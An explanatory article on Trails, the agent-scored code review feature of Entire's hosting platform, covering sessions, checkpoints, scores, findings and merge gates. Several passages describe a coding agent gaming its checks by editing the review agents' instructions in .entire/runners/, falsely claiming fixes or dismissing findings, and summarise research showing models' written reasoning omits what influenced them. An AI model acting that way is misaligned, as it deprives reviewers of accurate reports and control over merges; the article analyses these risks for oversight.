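# Trails, the code review feature of Entire's hosting platform for AI coding agents

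## Pull requests, coding agents and the company Entire

Trails is the code review feature of Entire, a hosting platform for software projects from a startup of the same name. The startup, led by former GitHub chief executive Thomas Dohmke, launched Trails on 26 October 2026 to replace the pull request, the page where GitHub users propose, discuss and approve code changes. In Trails, AI agents score each change. *Former GitHub CEO launches rival platform built for AI coding agents* (Bishop, 2026) reports the company's claim that developers can then merge the change without reading every line.

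### One change, from edit to merge

Most programmers keep their code in Git, a free program that records the history of a set of files. The files and their history make up a repository. Anyone with access can clone a repository, which means copying all of it, including the full history, to their own machine, as the programmer Simon Willison explains in his guide to working with coding agents.

Suppose a company runs a service that fetches data from another server and tries again when that server fails to answer. The service now tries ten times in quick succession, which puts more load on a server that is already failing. A developer wants it to try three times and pause before each try. Dolezal's *Git with the times* (2026), an essay on the tools developing around Git, also uses a change to a retry rule as its running example.

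She starts a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the team's main version alone until the change is ready. She edits the file and saves the result as a commit: a snapshot of the project with her name, the date and a short message about what she did. Git can compare any two snapshots. The comparison is a diff, in which a minus sign marks each line that the change removes and a plus sign each line that it adds:

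```diff
- max_retries = 10
- wait_seconds = 0
+ max_retries = 3
+ wait_seconds = 1
```

So far the change exists only on her laptop. To share it, she pushes the branch, which sends her new commits to the copy of the repository on a forge. A forge is a website that hosts Git repositories and provides tools for review and collaboration. GitHub is the most popular one, and *This Week in Source Control* (Nesbitt, 2026) also covers GitLab, Codeberg and several smaller ones. The push starts continuous integration (CI), in which a server builds the new code and runs the team's tests.

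Then she opens a pull request, a feature of the forge rather than of Git, to ask her colleagues to merge her branch into the main version. Its page shows her description of the change, the commits, the diff and the CI results, and has space for discussion. A colleague reads the diff and comments on the last line. If a thousand copies of the service each wait exactly one second, he writes, they will all hit the struggling server again at the same moment, so the pause should vary at random. She pushes another commit to the same branch, the page updates, and CI runs again. He approves, and one of them presses the merge button to add the branch to the main version. A team can set the forge to block the merge until enough people have approved and CI has passed.

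The most familiar use of review is to have a second reader catch defects before they reach customers, as happened with the comment about the random pause. Review also spreads knowledge. The colleague now knows that the retry rule exists and where to find it, so he can fix it while its author is on holiday. The pull request page also stays up after the merge. If the service fails six months later, investigators can look up who proposed the change, who approved it and which tests passed. Audited companies use the same pages as evidence that no one ships code alone.

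All of this conversation takes place after the code is written. *Software Is Made Between Commits*, an essay from the code editor company Zed, describes pull requests and review threads as a way of reattaching a discussion to code after the fact. Zed has a version control system built around conversations to sell, but the description is fair. It also helps explain why pull requests are an awkward fit for coding agents, because when an agent writes the code, much of the discussion has happened before anyone opens a pull request.

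### What happens in an agent session

A coding agent is an AI system that can both write and run code. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* gives Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google as examples, and defines an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The language model itself only produces text. Willison's *How coding agents work* explains that the software around the model adds instructions that the user does not see and gives the model tools to call, such as ones that read a file, edit it or run a command. When the model's output contains a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model for the next step.

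To fix the retry problem with such an agent, the developer types that the service is hammering a server that is down and should be gentler. The agent searches the repository for the retry code, reads two or three files, changes the limit from ten to five and runs the tests. One test takes too long and fails, so the agent lowers the limit to three. The tests then pass, and the agent commits the change. This run of work, including its prompts, replies and tool calls, is called a session.

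The final diff could be identical to one the developer would have written by hand. It shows the limit of three, but not the five or the slow test that ruled five out. As Dolezal points out, a reviewer who wonders why the limit is three needs the instructions and test results behind the diff. Entire's documentation similarly lists what a diff leaves out, including the request that started the work, the files the agent inspected, the commands it ran and the decisions it made. Entire has an interest in saying this, but Dwyer makes the same complaint about Git in *Entire.io Hands-On*, an outside test of the company's first tool, and adds that Git does not capture the approaches an agent tried and abandoned.

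When a person wrote the code, the reviewer could ask why they wrote it that way, and the author, having worked through the problem, would usually remember. A developer who typed one sentence to an agent may never have known that there was another option.

Dohmke made a stronger claim in *Hello Entire World* (2026), his announcement of the company. He wrote that the decisions behind agent-written code disappear as soon as a developer closes the session, and that Git preserves nothing about why a change happened. Neither claim is quite right. A commit message or pull request description can give the reason for a change, if someone writes it down. Sessions don't always disappear on closing either. Anthropic's documentation describes a Claude Code session as a saved conversation, stored locally, that the user can leave and resume. Willison (2025) had 379 megabytes of these logs on his machine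 in October 2025. He also found that Claude Code deletes them after 30 days unless the user changes a setting, and tsukuboshi's *I investigated the storage location and retention period* reports the same default.

So the log is lost more slowly than Dohmke suggested, at least with Claude Code, but this makes little difference to a reviewer. The log is stored on one developer's machine, outside the repository, so it is not pushed with the code and the colleague who reviews the change does not see it. Claude Code normally deletes it after a month.

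### Entire from February to October 2026

Entire started with this problem and added hosting and review later. According to Bloomberg Government's *Former GitHub CEO’s New Company Aims to Sync AI, Human Coders* (2026), Dohmke announced in August 2025 that he would leave GitHub. On 10 February 2026 he presented the new company and its $60 million seed round, a startup's first large investment. The venture firm Felicis led the round, which valued Entire at $300 million. Entire had 15 employees, according to its press release (2026), in which Felicis's managing partner claimed that no developer tools company had ever raised a larger seed round. The investors also included M12, the venture arm of GitHub's owner, Microsoft, although Entire now offers an alternative to GitHub.

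Entire released its first product, Checkpoints, the same day. It is an open-source command-line tool that saves an agent's session alongside the commit it led to. At first it worked only with Claude Code and Gemini CLI, but Entire has since added Codex, Cursor and others. The wider platform was planned for later in the year. Dohmke told Axios, for *Former GitHub CEO launches AI coding startup*, that Entire would integrate with other companies' agents and was not training models or building agents of its own.

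Entire was developing Trails well before its launch, using pull requests. On 26 May 2026, the GitHub user dipree opened a pull request titled *feat: add trail review CLI* to merge nine commits into the main version of Entire's command-line tool. The commits added commands for working with the problems that reviewers report on a trail. The pull request's description began with a link to trail 425 on Entire's own site, so the company was already running trails alongside pull requests.

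On 6 July, Dohmke hypothesized in *How Version Control Will Evolve for the Agent Boom* (2026) that session logs are now the most important artifact in software development and belong in the repository with the code. Two days later, Entire opened a preview of a Git network to people on a waiting list. According to Riley's *Ex-GitHub chief's Entire opens distributed Git network for the AI agent era* (2026), a developer could mirror an existing GitHub repository on Entire in a single step, and agents would then clone and pull from the mirror while the code stayed on GitHub. Mirroring was meant to move the agents' heavy traffic off GitHub's servers, where rate limits can slow the agents down. Teams could not yet start a new repository on Entire, but that feature was due in the following months.

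Since 26 October, Entire has hosted repositories itself, let anyone sign up without a waiting list, and used Trails in place of the pull request, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Entire öffnet Forge*. Kelly (2026), in *Former GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke's startup just unveiled a GitHub alternative*, describes the result as a forge with the same basic abilities as GitHub plus a twist for AI. Entire aims to replace the pull request, but customers don't have to give it up. A team can keep mirroring a GitHub repository and use a trail on top of an ordinary pull request. The platform also offers a choice of hosting regions, search across code and sessions, and pushes that are up to 89 times faster than GitHub's in the company's own benchmark.

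According to InfoQ's *Entire's Git Forge Rethinks Git Collaboration for Coding Agents* (2026), the premise behind the launch is that pull requests do not suit a setting in which agents write, review and revise code at high speed. Nesbitt counted four organisations that published posts within one fortnight in October about reworking source control or Git hosting to handle the volume of agent traffic. Two of the four, Anthropic and GitHub, wrote about storage and throughput, while Entire's post was the only one that also proposed a different page for the reviewer.

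The platform was probably still in preview in early December 2026. Cornelißen, citing the German news site heise, had described it as a preview two days after the launch, and no announcement that the preview had ended had turned up since. On its home page in early November, however, Entire told visitors to "Replace the PR with Trails" and invited them to get started.

Hosting and Trails are free during the preview. Users pay only for the language model usage of the agents that review their code, after a one-time $100 credit that lasts 90 days. According to Cornelißen, Entire has not said whether the platform will stay free after the preview.

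## What a trail contains and how it reaches a merge

A trail is Entire's record of one piece of work, starting with a written goal or a first push and ending with the merge. It has a title and a description, one or more branches, links to the agent sessions behind the code, the review agents' scores and findings, and the conditions the work must meet before it can merge. People see it as a web page, and agents can read and edit parts of it through Entire's command-line tool.

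The record started out much simpler, with no scores, findings or gates. Entire's *trail* (2026), a code package from April, defines its fields: a title and a longer text, an author, a priority, a type such as bug or feature, the branch with the work on it, and the base, which is the branch it should merge into. Each reviewer has a status of pending, approved or changes requested, and the record can include a discussion with replies. A comment in the code describes the layout as matching the format of a pull request on the web, and a GitHub user would recognise nearly all of it. The exception is a list of checkpoints, which are Entire's saved agent sessions. According to the package's documentation, the trail explains why people wanted the change and what it was, while the checkpoints cover how and when the agent made it.

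In April, Entire also kept trails on a separate branch of the repository, so a team could copy them with the rest of its Git data. It has since dropped the package that did this. By August, Entire's command-line tool was reading and editing trails through the company's servers, according to the release notes for version 0.10.2. A team that left Entire would keep its code and its session records, which Entire still stores in Git, but it would probably need an export to keep its scores, findings and approvals.

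### From a written goal to a merge

Entire's home page illustrates Trails with item 1009 in a repository called api, titled "Add rate limiting to the public API". Rate limiting caps the number of requests one customer can send in a given time, so that a runaway program can't slow the service for everyone else. The home page shows little beyond the title, two branches and their sizes, so the other details in the example below are fictional, but the steps are the ones Entire uses.

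A trail can begin with only a goal, before it has any code or a branch. For example, a product manager opens a trail and writes that each customer may send 100 requests a minute, that the API should refuse any further requests, and that the company's internal services are exempt. When a developer starts work, she links a branch to the trail with a command that Entire added to its tool for this purpose. A branch can belong to only one trail, so the tool refuses to link a branch that already has one.

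Work can also begin with a push from an agent. The April code had a function that made a title for the trail from the branch name, so `feature/rate-limits` would become "Rate limits". That title works as a label but leaves out the 100 requests and the exemption. A team that wants review agents to compare the code with its purpose still has to write the purpose down, either in the trail or in the prompts to the coding agent.

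The developer gives the goal to a coding agent, which works on the linked branch. On the home page, a branch named `jagregory/rate-limits` adds 1,230 lines, removes 228 and has a Claude Code session attached. Under the same title, `khaong/drop-v1-routes` adds 832 lines, removes 41,678 and has a Codex session attached. Judging by its name, the second branch deletes an old version of the API, perhaps so that nobody has to add rate limits to it. Few reviewers would read 1,230 new lines closely, let alone 41,678 deleted ones.

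Cornelißen reports that a trail can also span several repositories, and the home page advertises a single view of the changes in all of them. For example, a team adding rate limiting might change the server in one repository to refuse excess requests and the client library in another to wait and try again. If the server change merges a week before the library change, customers' programs will start failing in between. A reviewer with both changes on one page can at least see the dependency. Neither Cornelißen nor the home page explains whether Entire merges the repositories together or one at a time.

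When the agent pushes its branch, CI runs the tests and the review agents examine the code. If the review agents report problems, the coding agent can fetch these from the command line. dipree's pull request from May included a command that follows a trail live, printing a line when a review begins on a new version of the code and another for each problem reported. The coding agent fixes the problems and pushes again, which restarts the tests and reviews, and no person has to do anything between rounds. Entire's slogan for this on its home page is to let agents loop until the evals, its other name for scores, are green.

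Once the trail meets all its conditions, the page marks it as ready. In the home page's demonstration, a colleague has approved it by this point. When someone merges the trail, its status changes to merged. In the April version, a trail could also be a draft, open, in progress, in review or closed. A developer running a dozen agents will have many trails at once, and Entire's *Bring the full story of your code wherever you work* advertises a command that filters them by status to find the ones waiting for her.

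### Scores

A score is one review agent's rating of the whole change on one question. According to Cornelißen, who draws on Dohmke's launch post, several review agents examine the code independently after every push, and each gives a score with its reasons. The scores are at the top of the trail's page. The page shows the previous five runs beside the current one, so readers can see whether the scores have settled.

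This history is mainly useful in the repair loop. If the Security score on the rate-limiting trail was poor for three pushes, improved on the fourth and then stayed there, the agent probably made a lasting fix. If the score keeps changing while the agent is only editing comments, the problem is more likely to be in the scoring. The history covers only six runs, though, which an agent that pushes every five minutes gets through in half an hour.

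The questions vary by repository. According to Cornelißen, Entire uses Security, Slop and Human Review Required in many of its own repositories. Its home page shows Risk at 7%, Intent drift at 3%, Slop at "Low" and Test coverage at 84%, which are demonstration values, not results from a real project. Entire's *runner*, which documents a command for setting up review agents (called runners), has a third set that includes risk, confidence, drift, security and review.

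Entire does not define any of these scores or give their scales on its home page or in that command's documentation, so the last column of the table is a guess based on their names.

| Score | Where it appears | What it probably measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Entire's own repositories, runner set | Whether the change opens a way in for attackers |
| Slop | Entire's own repositories, home page | Padding, repetition and other careless work typical of generated code |
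| Human Review Required | Entire's own repositories | Whether a person should look at the change before it merges |
| Risk | Home page, runner set | How likely the change is to cause trouble, or how bad the trouble would be |
| Intent drift | Home page, runner set (as "drift") | How far the code has moved away from the stated goal |
| Test coverage | Home page | How much of the code runs when the tests run |
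| Confidence | Runner set | How sure the agent is, either of the code or of its own review |

The missing definitions matter most for Risk. The 7% on the home page could be a position on a scale from 0 to 100, meaning only "low". But if it's the probability that a change will break something, a team that merges 50 such changes a week should expect three or four breakages a week, which most teams would find alarming.

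Test coverage is the share of lines that run during tests, which an ordinary program can count exactly without AI. The 84% could refer to the 1,230 new lines in the rate-limiting branch, in which case about 200 of them have never run in a test. It could also refer to the whole repository, where the figure would hardly change even if none of the new lines were tested. In either case, a test can run a line without checking that the result is right.

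An agent that scores Intent drift needs a statement of the intent, which it could take from the trail's description or from the prompts in the linked sessions. The two can differ. Suppose the developer tells the coding agent halfway through to exempt one large customer from the limit. The finished code has drifted from the description, but it does exactly what the developer last asked for. A product manager would probably want a high drift score here, which would annoy the developer.

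Human Review Required is an odd score because it is advice about what to do next. It probably also has the most at stake. A wrong Slop score leaves the team with some ugly code, but if the team follows a wrong Human Review Required score, a change that needed a human reader merges without one.

### Findings

A finding is one specific problem, with a severity and a location in the code. Entire's home page shows two examples. The high-severity one points to a line where an export feature skips the permission check, so any signed-in user could read other teams' discussions. The low-severity one is about long invoice amounts covering a status badge on narrow screens. A developer can act on either immediately, which is harder with a figure like "Risk: 7%".

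dipree's pull request describes findings in more detail, as they stood five months before the launch. Besides the severity and location, a finding could have a title, an explanation, a number for the reporter's confidence and a patch, meaning a ready-made edit that would fix the problem. On the rate-limiting trail, a review agent might file one like this:

```bash
entire trail finding add \
  --title "Customers can get around the limit" \
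  --body "The address we count by comes from the customer." \
  --severity high \
  --confidence 0.9 \
  --file src/limits/counter.ts \
  --line 42
```

The new code counts requests by network address, and it takes the address from a field that the sender fills in. A customer who puts a different made-up address in every request will never reach the limit. People can file findings with the same command.

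A finding starts as open. Whoever deals with it can mark it as resolved, with a note naming the commit that contains the fix, or dismiss it, with a note on why it doesn't apply. Resolved and dismissed findings can be reopened. The summary of a trail in dipree's pull request also counts stale findings, presumably those whose code has changed since the review. If a finding includes a patch, one command tests whether the patch still fits the code, and another applies it and marks the finding as resolved.

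That last command is convenient, but a patch can fit the code without solving the problem. The pull request's description also mentions no limit on who may close a finding, so at least in May, the agent that wrote the code could apparently resolve or dismiss findings about that code. If the agent falsely claims to have fixed a problem, the review agents may report it again when they check the code after the next push. A dismissal is harder to catch because it needs no new code, so there may be no further push or review before the merge. A team that relies on findings should read the short reasons given for dismissals.

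### Gates and what can block a merge

A gate is a condition, set by a team for a repository, that every trail there must meet before it can merge. Cornelißen lists gates for open findings, CI results and human approvals. The panel on Entire's home page shows these three and a fourth for deployment, which probably means that the new code has run successfully in some test environment. In the demonstration, a colleague has approved the change, no finding blocks it, and all five checks and all five deployments have passed. The CI results come from other companies. At launch, Entire connected to Buildkite and Depot, which both offer commands to carry over a team's existing GitHub workflows.

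Scores, findings and gates can give different indications of whether a trail is ready to merge. For example, the rate-limiting branch, with the home page's values, scores 7% for risk, 3% for intent drift, low for slop and 84% for test coverage. All five CI checks pass, but the high-severity finding about made-up addresses is still open. The change as a whole is tidy, tested and close to its goal, and CI passes because no test sends false addresses. The finding concerns only one of the 1,230 lines, but that line lets anyone get around the rate limiter. A reviewer who looked only at the scores would merge it. The gate for open findings stops the merge until someone fixes the line or gives a reason for dismissing the finding.

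A trail can also have a terrible Slop score and no findings. For example, the agent may have copied the same function into six files and written a paragraph of commentary above each copy. The code works, so CI passes, and no single line is wrong enough to report. Neither Cornelißen nor Entire's home page lists a score among the gates, so as far as Entire has described the feature, a bad score can't block the merge by itself. The invitation to let agents loop until the evals are green gives the coding agent a stopping point, but it doesn't imply that a trail with a red score can't merge. A bad score would then matter only if the coding agent responds to it, or if a person notices it and withholds approval. A team that wants sloppy code to block a merge could probably configure a review agent to report it as a high-severity finding, which would trigger the findings gate.

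It's also unclear how strict the findings gate is. Cornelißen says a trail can merge only after someone has resolved every finding or dismissed it with a reason. But the home page's panel reads "None blocking", which suggests that a trail can merge with some findings still open. The overlapping invoice badge could reasonably be one of these. Perhaps teams choose how severe a finding must be to block a merge.

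The evidence suggests that a team can do without human approval. Each repository has its own gates, and the home page refers to all *required* gates being satisfied, so approval appears to be one of several optional conditions. A score named Human Review Required would also make little sense if every change needed human review. On the other hand, the home page's demonstration includes an approval, and the company's pitch, as Bishop reports it, is about developers who merge without reading every line, so a developer still does the merging. Entire hasn't explicitly said that a trail can merge with no person involved. If a team leaves out the approval gate, none of the other gates on either list requires anyone to have looked at the code.

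Even with the gate in place, the panel records the same approval whether a reviewer reads the diff line by line or glances at four good scores.

### Setting up the review agents

Teams can write their own review agents, either in Entire's web interface or as JSON files in the repository. The team behind the api repository might want one that checks whether every new public API endpoint has a rate limit, so that nobody has to remember to do it.

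Most teams will probably start from Entire's default review agents, which are generic templates that the setup command can adapt to a repository. The command gathers the project's documentation and structure, its merged pull requests and issues, the parts of the code that agents' sessions have changed most often, and the findings on earlier trails. By default it samples the 20 most recent pull requests, issues and trails. It then rewrites the templates with one call to an AI model. If most of a team's past findings were about missing access checks, the Security agent's new instructions would presumably include looking for those. Developers can preview the result as a diff, adapt a single review agent, or print the prompt and give it to their own agent.

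Entire labels the command experimental and leaves it out of the tool's main help page. In the documentation, Entire also warns that the automatic mode rewrites the files in place, and recommends checking the diff before committing.

That diff is also worth checking because a coding agent that can edit the code can normally edit these files too. They are in the same repository, in `.entire/runners/`. An agent told to keep going until the scores are green could easily get there by softening the instructions of the agents that give the scores. It might do this without malice, by updating a review rule it thinks is out of date.

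How serious this is depends on which copy of the files Entire uses. If the review agents read their instructions from the main version, an edit on the branch doesn't affect that branch's review, and people can spot it before it merges. If they read them from the branch under review, an edit can loosen the rules used to review it. The command's documentation doesn't specify which copy they read.

Entire has already fixed a related problem in its command-line tool. One setting, in a file shared with everyone through the repository, named a program to run on every push. According to the August release notes, someone could have proposed a change that altered this setting and added a harmful program, which would then have run on the computer of every developer who pushed. Entire now accepts the setting only from a private file outside the repository's history. Review instructions are harder to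 move to a private file because the whole team needs to share them.

### Where the review agents run

According to Cornelißen, the review agents are Claude Code and Codex, so the same product may well both write and review a change. The agents run in sandboxes, temporary cloud computers isolated from other systems, where they can open files and run commands without damaging anything important. Entire rents the sandboxes from Daytona and E2B.

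A team that turns on Trails therefore shares its code with companies besides Entire. Daytona or E2B handles it during the review. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude Code and Codex, presumably receive at least the parts that their models read. Cornelißen advises customers to add the extra providers to their list of subcontractors, a record that European companies keep for data protection.

The hosting region determines where Entire stores the repository, so a company that picks Frankfurt can't assume that reviews also run there. In its July 2026 privacy policy, Entire says it aims to process personal data from the European Economic Area within the area where possible, but Cornelißen found no link to a standard data processing agreement, only an address for requests. He considers a trial with an unimportant repository harmless. For code that involves customers, he would first ask for the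 agreement and find out what data reaches the sandbox companies.

### What the reviews cost

The preconfigured runners are free, but users pay in advance for the tokens their models use. A token is a piece of text, often a little shorter than a word. Users start with a $100 credit, which requires no credit card.

Cornelißen gives no price per token, but he does point out what drives the bill:

cost per day = review agents per push × pushes per day × token cost of one review

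As a rough estimate, suppose that four review agents run on every push, one for each score on the home page, and that each review takes ten steps. Because the software sends the whole conversation back at every step, suppose the model receives 15,000 tokens each time, or 150,000 per review. At an assumed price of $3 per million, those tokens cost 45 cents. A few thousand tokens of output at $15 per million bring the total to about 50 cents per review, or about $2 per push. All of the starting figures are assumptions, and real reviews could easily cost several times more or less.

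| Pushes per day | Cost per day | How long $100 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4 | 25 working days |
| 10 | $20 | 5 working days |
| 50 | $100 | 1 working day |

The credit expires after 90 days, or about 64 working days. At $2 a push, it would last that long only for someone who pushes less than once a working day. A person who writes code by hand and shares it when it's finished might push that rarely, but an agent in a repair loop pushes more often. If the agent needs six pushes to fix the rate-limiting branch, reviewing that branch costs $12, and the credit pays for eight such branches.

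Larger diffs also cost more to review. The branch that deletes the old API has 42,510 changed lines, about 29 times as many as the rate-limiting branch. At ten tokens a line, a review agent that read the whole diff once would use about 425,000 tokens, or $1.28 at the assumed price. Four such agents would cost more than $5 per push, mostly for reading deleted code. A well-designed review agent would skip most of the deletions.

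Teams can lower the bill by running fewer review agents or writing cheaper ones. The easiest way to save money is probably to have the coding agent run the tests locally and push only when they pass, because unpushed commits don't trigger a review. Cornelißen suggests counting pushes and agents during the first few weeks.

When the credit runs out, the review agents stop but everything else continues, which could let unreviewed code merge. Suppose a coding agent then pushes a change. CI passes, and there are no open findings because no agent has reviewed the push. If the findings gate only counts open findings, it treats this push the same as one that review agents have found clean. Entire may well have a safeguard, such as requiring a completed review of the latest push. A team that has made human approval optional should test the gate with an empty account before relying on it.

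## How agent sessions are recorded and what they tell a reviewer

Entire promises on its home page that a trail lets a team trace code to the session that produced it. Its open-source command-line tool does most of the work needed for this on the developer's own computer, before the code reaches a forge. Two days after the first release, the programmer Julien Danjou pointed Claude Code at the tool's source and asked how it worked. *How Entire Works Under the Hood* (Danjou, 2026) explains the design. The account fits Entire's later documentation well, except that Entire has since changed the storage.

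### From a prompt to a checkpoint

The tool relies on hooks, which are commands that another program runs automatically at set moments. A developer installs them by running `entire enable` once in a repository. *Agent Hooks* (Nodari and Scarlett, 2026) describes two sets. Agent hooks run during a session, for example when the developer submits a prompt or the agent finishes its turn. Git hooks run when someone commits or pushes. Every coding agent has its own hook system, so Entire has a small piece of code for each agent that translates its events into a common form.

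The developer with the retry problem gives the task to Claude Code. Before the agent starts, a hook compares her files with the last saved state so that Entire can later separate her edits from the agent's. When the agent finishes its turn, another hook runs, and Claude Code passes Entire the session's ID and the location of the log that Claude Code writes anyway. According to Danjou, Entire reads this log to get the prompts, the files the agent changed, the number of tokens used and the agent's last message, which serves as a summary.

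Entire also saves a snapshot of her files on a shadow branch, a temporary branch that stays on her machine. This leaves her own branch unchanged. Entire skips the snapshot if the files haven't changed since the last one. If the agent makes a mistake, she can return to an earlier snapshot.

Entire makes the permanent record only when she or the agent commits. A Git hook then adds a line called a trailer to the end of the commit message:

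```text
Make retries gentler on a failing server

Entire-Checkpoint: 01KVBJCWYA4YW6J5M9GP655HZN
```

The long string is the ID of a checkpoint. Entire stores the session's prompts, transcript, token counts and list of touched files under this ID, and later deletes the shadow branch. The permanent checkpoint doesn't include a copy of the source files, since the commit already has them. When she pushes her code, the checkpoint goes to the remote repository with it, unless she has turned this off.

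A reviewer can use the ID in the commit to open the session, or follow it from the session back to the commit. In February, Danjou noticed that Entire stored the branch name but no link to a pull request, which made it hard to list all the sessions behind a proposed change. Trails fix this by grouping the checkpoints from one piece of work.

### Where Entire stores checkpoints, and how the link can break

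Entire originally stored all checkpoints on one shared branch, `entire/checkpoints/v1`. Danjou expected this branch to bloat, because it also collected sessions from abandoned experiments and Entire had no rule for deleting old ones. In July, Marvin (2026) announced on Entire's blog that each checkpoint could instead get its own ref, a named pointer inside the repository, so that agents working in parallel don't compete to update one branch. Separate refs became the default in version 0.10.0 and keep pushes and reads fast as the history grows, according to Entire's *Checkpoint Storage*, but they don't make the history smaller.

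Repositories that enabled Entire before version 0.10.0 stay on the shared branch until someone switches them, and Entire can read both formats. The project's GitHub front page still described only the shared branch in August, so a reader who follows it may look for new checkpoints in the wrong place.

The trailer is a sensible link because an ID in the commit message normally survives when a developer rewrites the commit, for example to move it onto a newer version of the code. Rewriting changes the commit's hash, which Git calculates from the commit's contents and uses to identify it. Entire considered Git notes, which attach extra information to a commit without editing its message, but notes depend on the hash and an ordinary push doesn't include them.

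Accounts differ on whether the link from code to sessions survives a squash merge, in which a forge combines all the commits on a branch into one. Danjou warned that squashing five commits makes their trailers disappear, leaving the sessions in storage with no link from the merged code. Scarlett (2026), in *The Entire CLI*, lists squashing among the operations that the link can survive. Both can be right, because the IDs are kept if the new commit's message includes the old messages and lost if someone replaces them with a one-line description. A team that squashes its branches can check this on one merge before it relies on tracing code back to sessions.

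Some code has no recorded session. Entire acknowledges that hooks sometimes don't run and that capture can start late, so it lets developers attach a session to a checkpoint afterwards. The tool also doesn't support every product. In August it worked with GitHub Copilot in the terminal but not in VS Code. And no hook runs when a developer pastes in code from a chatbot in the browser.

### The diff, the message, the transcript and the reason

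A reviewer who opens a trail to find out why the retry limit is three could be looking for several kinds of information, and a checkpoint is much more useful for some than for others.

| | What it is | In the retry example |
|---|---|---|
| Diff | What changed in the code | The limit went from ten to three |
| Commit message | What the author, a person or an agent, wrote about the change | "Make retries gentler on a failing server" |
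| Transcript | What the developer and the agent wrote, and what the agent did | The request, an attempt with five, a slow test that failed, then three |
| Reason | What made the model write three and not another number | Probably the failed test, but no file records this |

A transcript combines a log of events with the model's explanations of its actions. The software around the model records the prompts, commands and test results, so a reviewer can treat those parts as reliable. The model's explanations are text it generated, and they can be wrong. The people promoting checkpoints tend to treat the transcript and the reason for a change as the same thing. Dohmke wrote at the launch that every change could now be traced to "the reasoning that produced it", and Danjou, in *Agent-Written Code Needs More Than Git*, calls the transcript "the actual reasoning behind the code".

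Transcripts are most useful for finding out what a person wanted. Entire's tutorial *Investigate Why Code Exists* gives an example from a sample game. A new developer finds that players can open the leaderboard from the menu or directly at `/leaderboard`, and she wonders whether the direct route is a leftover she can delete. The command `entire blame` shows which commit last changed the line, and `entire why` retrieves the session and the original prompt. After AI agents investigate further, she learns that somebody wanted the direct route, so she should keep it.

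Entire chose this example for a tutorial, and real histories will be messier. Still, the diff alone would not have settled the question, and the prompt is direct evidence of what the person asked for. For the same reason, prompts are a better basis for the Intent drift score than the agent's own account of its work.

### Code that someone edited by hand

Suppose the developer decides after the session that the pause between retries should vary at random. She makes that edit herself and commits it with the agent's work. A reviewer who searches the transcript for the reason for the change won't find it, because she never discussed it with the agent.

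Entire tries to flag such cases by calculating how much of a commit the agent wrote. Entire's *Core Concepts*, an older documentation page, gives an example in which the agent wrote 146 of 200 lines, or 73%. Entire suggests that reviewers use this breakdown to decide when to inspect the transcript more closely.

The percentage is only a rough measure of the agent's contribution. In Danjou's example, the agent wrote 150 lines, and a person added 25 and modified 10 of the agent's. The recorded share is 85.7% (150 divided by 175), so the ten modified lines don't affect it, although a person's corrections to the agent's code may most deserve a reviewer's attention.

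Reviewers also can't easily tell who wrote a particular line. `entire blame` labels each line as AI, mixed or human, but the label describes the whole commit that last changed the line. Entire warns that a line edited by hand inside an AI commit is still labeled AI. The opposite error seems just as likely, because "human" means only that the commit has no agent session data, so a function pasted from a chatbot would also be labeled human.

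Entire says it avoids permanent line-by-line records because lines move, split and merge as people rewrite the history, so the records would need constant repair. Developers can get most of the benefit of such records by committing the agent's work first, then making manual edits in a separate commit with a message that explains them.

### Work spread over several sessions

Larger changes rarely come from one session. For the rate-limiting trail, a developer might compare designs with Claude Code on Monday, have it write the limiter on Tuesday and ask Codex to fix the tests on Wednesday. If she commits only at the end, one checkpoint can contain several sessions. Entire then shows a single combined diff and keeps the details of each session separate. When an agent starts helper agents, Entire can record their sessions under the main one, although as of August this didn't yet work for every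 agent.

This preserves the material, but the reviewer has to piece it together. If the Tuesday session exempted internal services from the limit and the Wednesday session removed the exemption to make a test pass, a reviewer who reads only Tuesday's transcript will think the exemption still exists. The diff is a better guide to what the code does now, and the sessions can help explain how it got that way.

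Monday's session settled the design but changed no files, so it may have no commit to be linked to and is easy to lose. Entire lets developers attach a session like this afterwards, but they have to remember to do it. Recording the decision as a written goal in the trail's description would be more dependable.

### When the agent's stated reason is not the cause

Suppose the agent needs a library for counting requests. It reads thirty files, and an old comment in one of them mentions a library called fastcount. The agent installs fastcount and writes that it chose the library for its speed. The transcript would look the same whether speed was the real reason or the agent would have picked any library the comment named and added a plausible justification.

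In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very likely the cause, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning before the answer mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint also tended to be longer, so a long and careful explanation may still leave out what influenced the answer.

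In a further experiment, a model was trained in six settings that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This behavior is uncomfortably similar to that of a coding agent that has learned to get tests to pass by any means that works.

These results don't transfer directly to a coding session. The models are now several generations old, the tasks were quiz questions, and a model can follow a hint like "the answer is A" without working anything out. The evaluation group METR argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that this last point matters a great deal. When METR repeated the test with hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing, the reasoning almost always showed that the models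 had used them.

So a transcript is probably a fairly good guide to long tasks, such as tracking down a bug over forty commands. The agent can hardly do that without leaving traces, and the tool calls record its actions whatever it writes about them. Quick choices are more like the quiz questions, because an agent can pick a library, set a retry limit or leave out a check in a single step. These are often the choices a reviewer would want to ask about.

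A reviewer who needs to know the cause can copy the researchers' method by deleting the old comment, rerunning the prompt several times and counting how often the agent still picks fastcount. This takes time and tokens, so few people will do it for an ordinary change. It's usually enough to check whether the stated reason is good. If fastcount is fast, safe and well maintained, the team can keep it, regardless of why the agent chose it.

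### Whether transcripts help reviewers

Dohmke claimed in July that storing sessions with the code leads to "far faster review periods", but he cited no study. Scarlett makes the more modest claim that a reviewer can look at the prompt and session history first, then decide which parts of the code need a closer reading. She gives no measurements either.

Session transcripts could help or hinder a reviewer. A reviewer who finds the slow test in the transcript doesn't have to ask about the limit of three. But a session can be far longer than the diff it produced, and a confident explanation might make a reviewer less critical of the code. To test this fairly, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same changes with known bugs, show the transcripts to only one group, and compare how long each group took and how many bugs it found.

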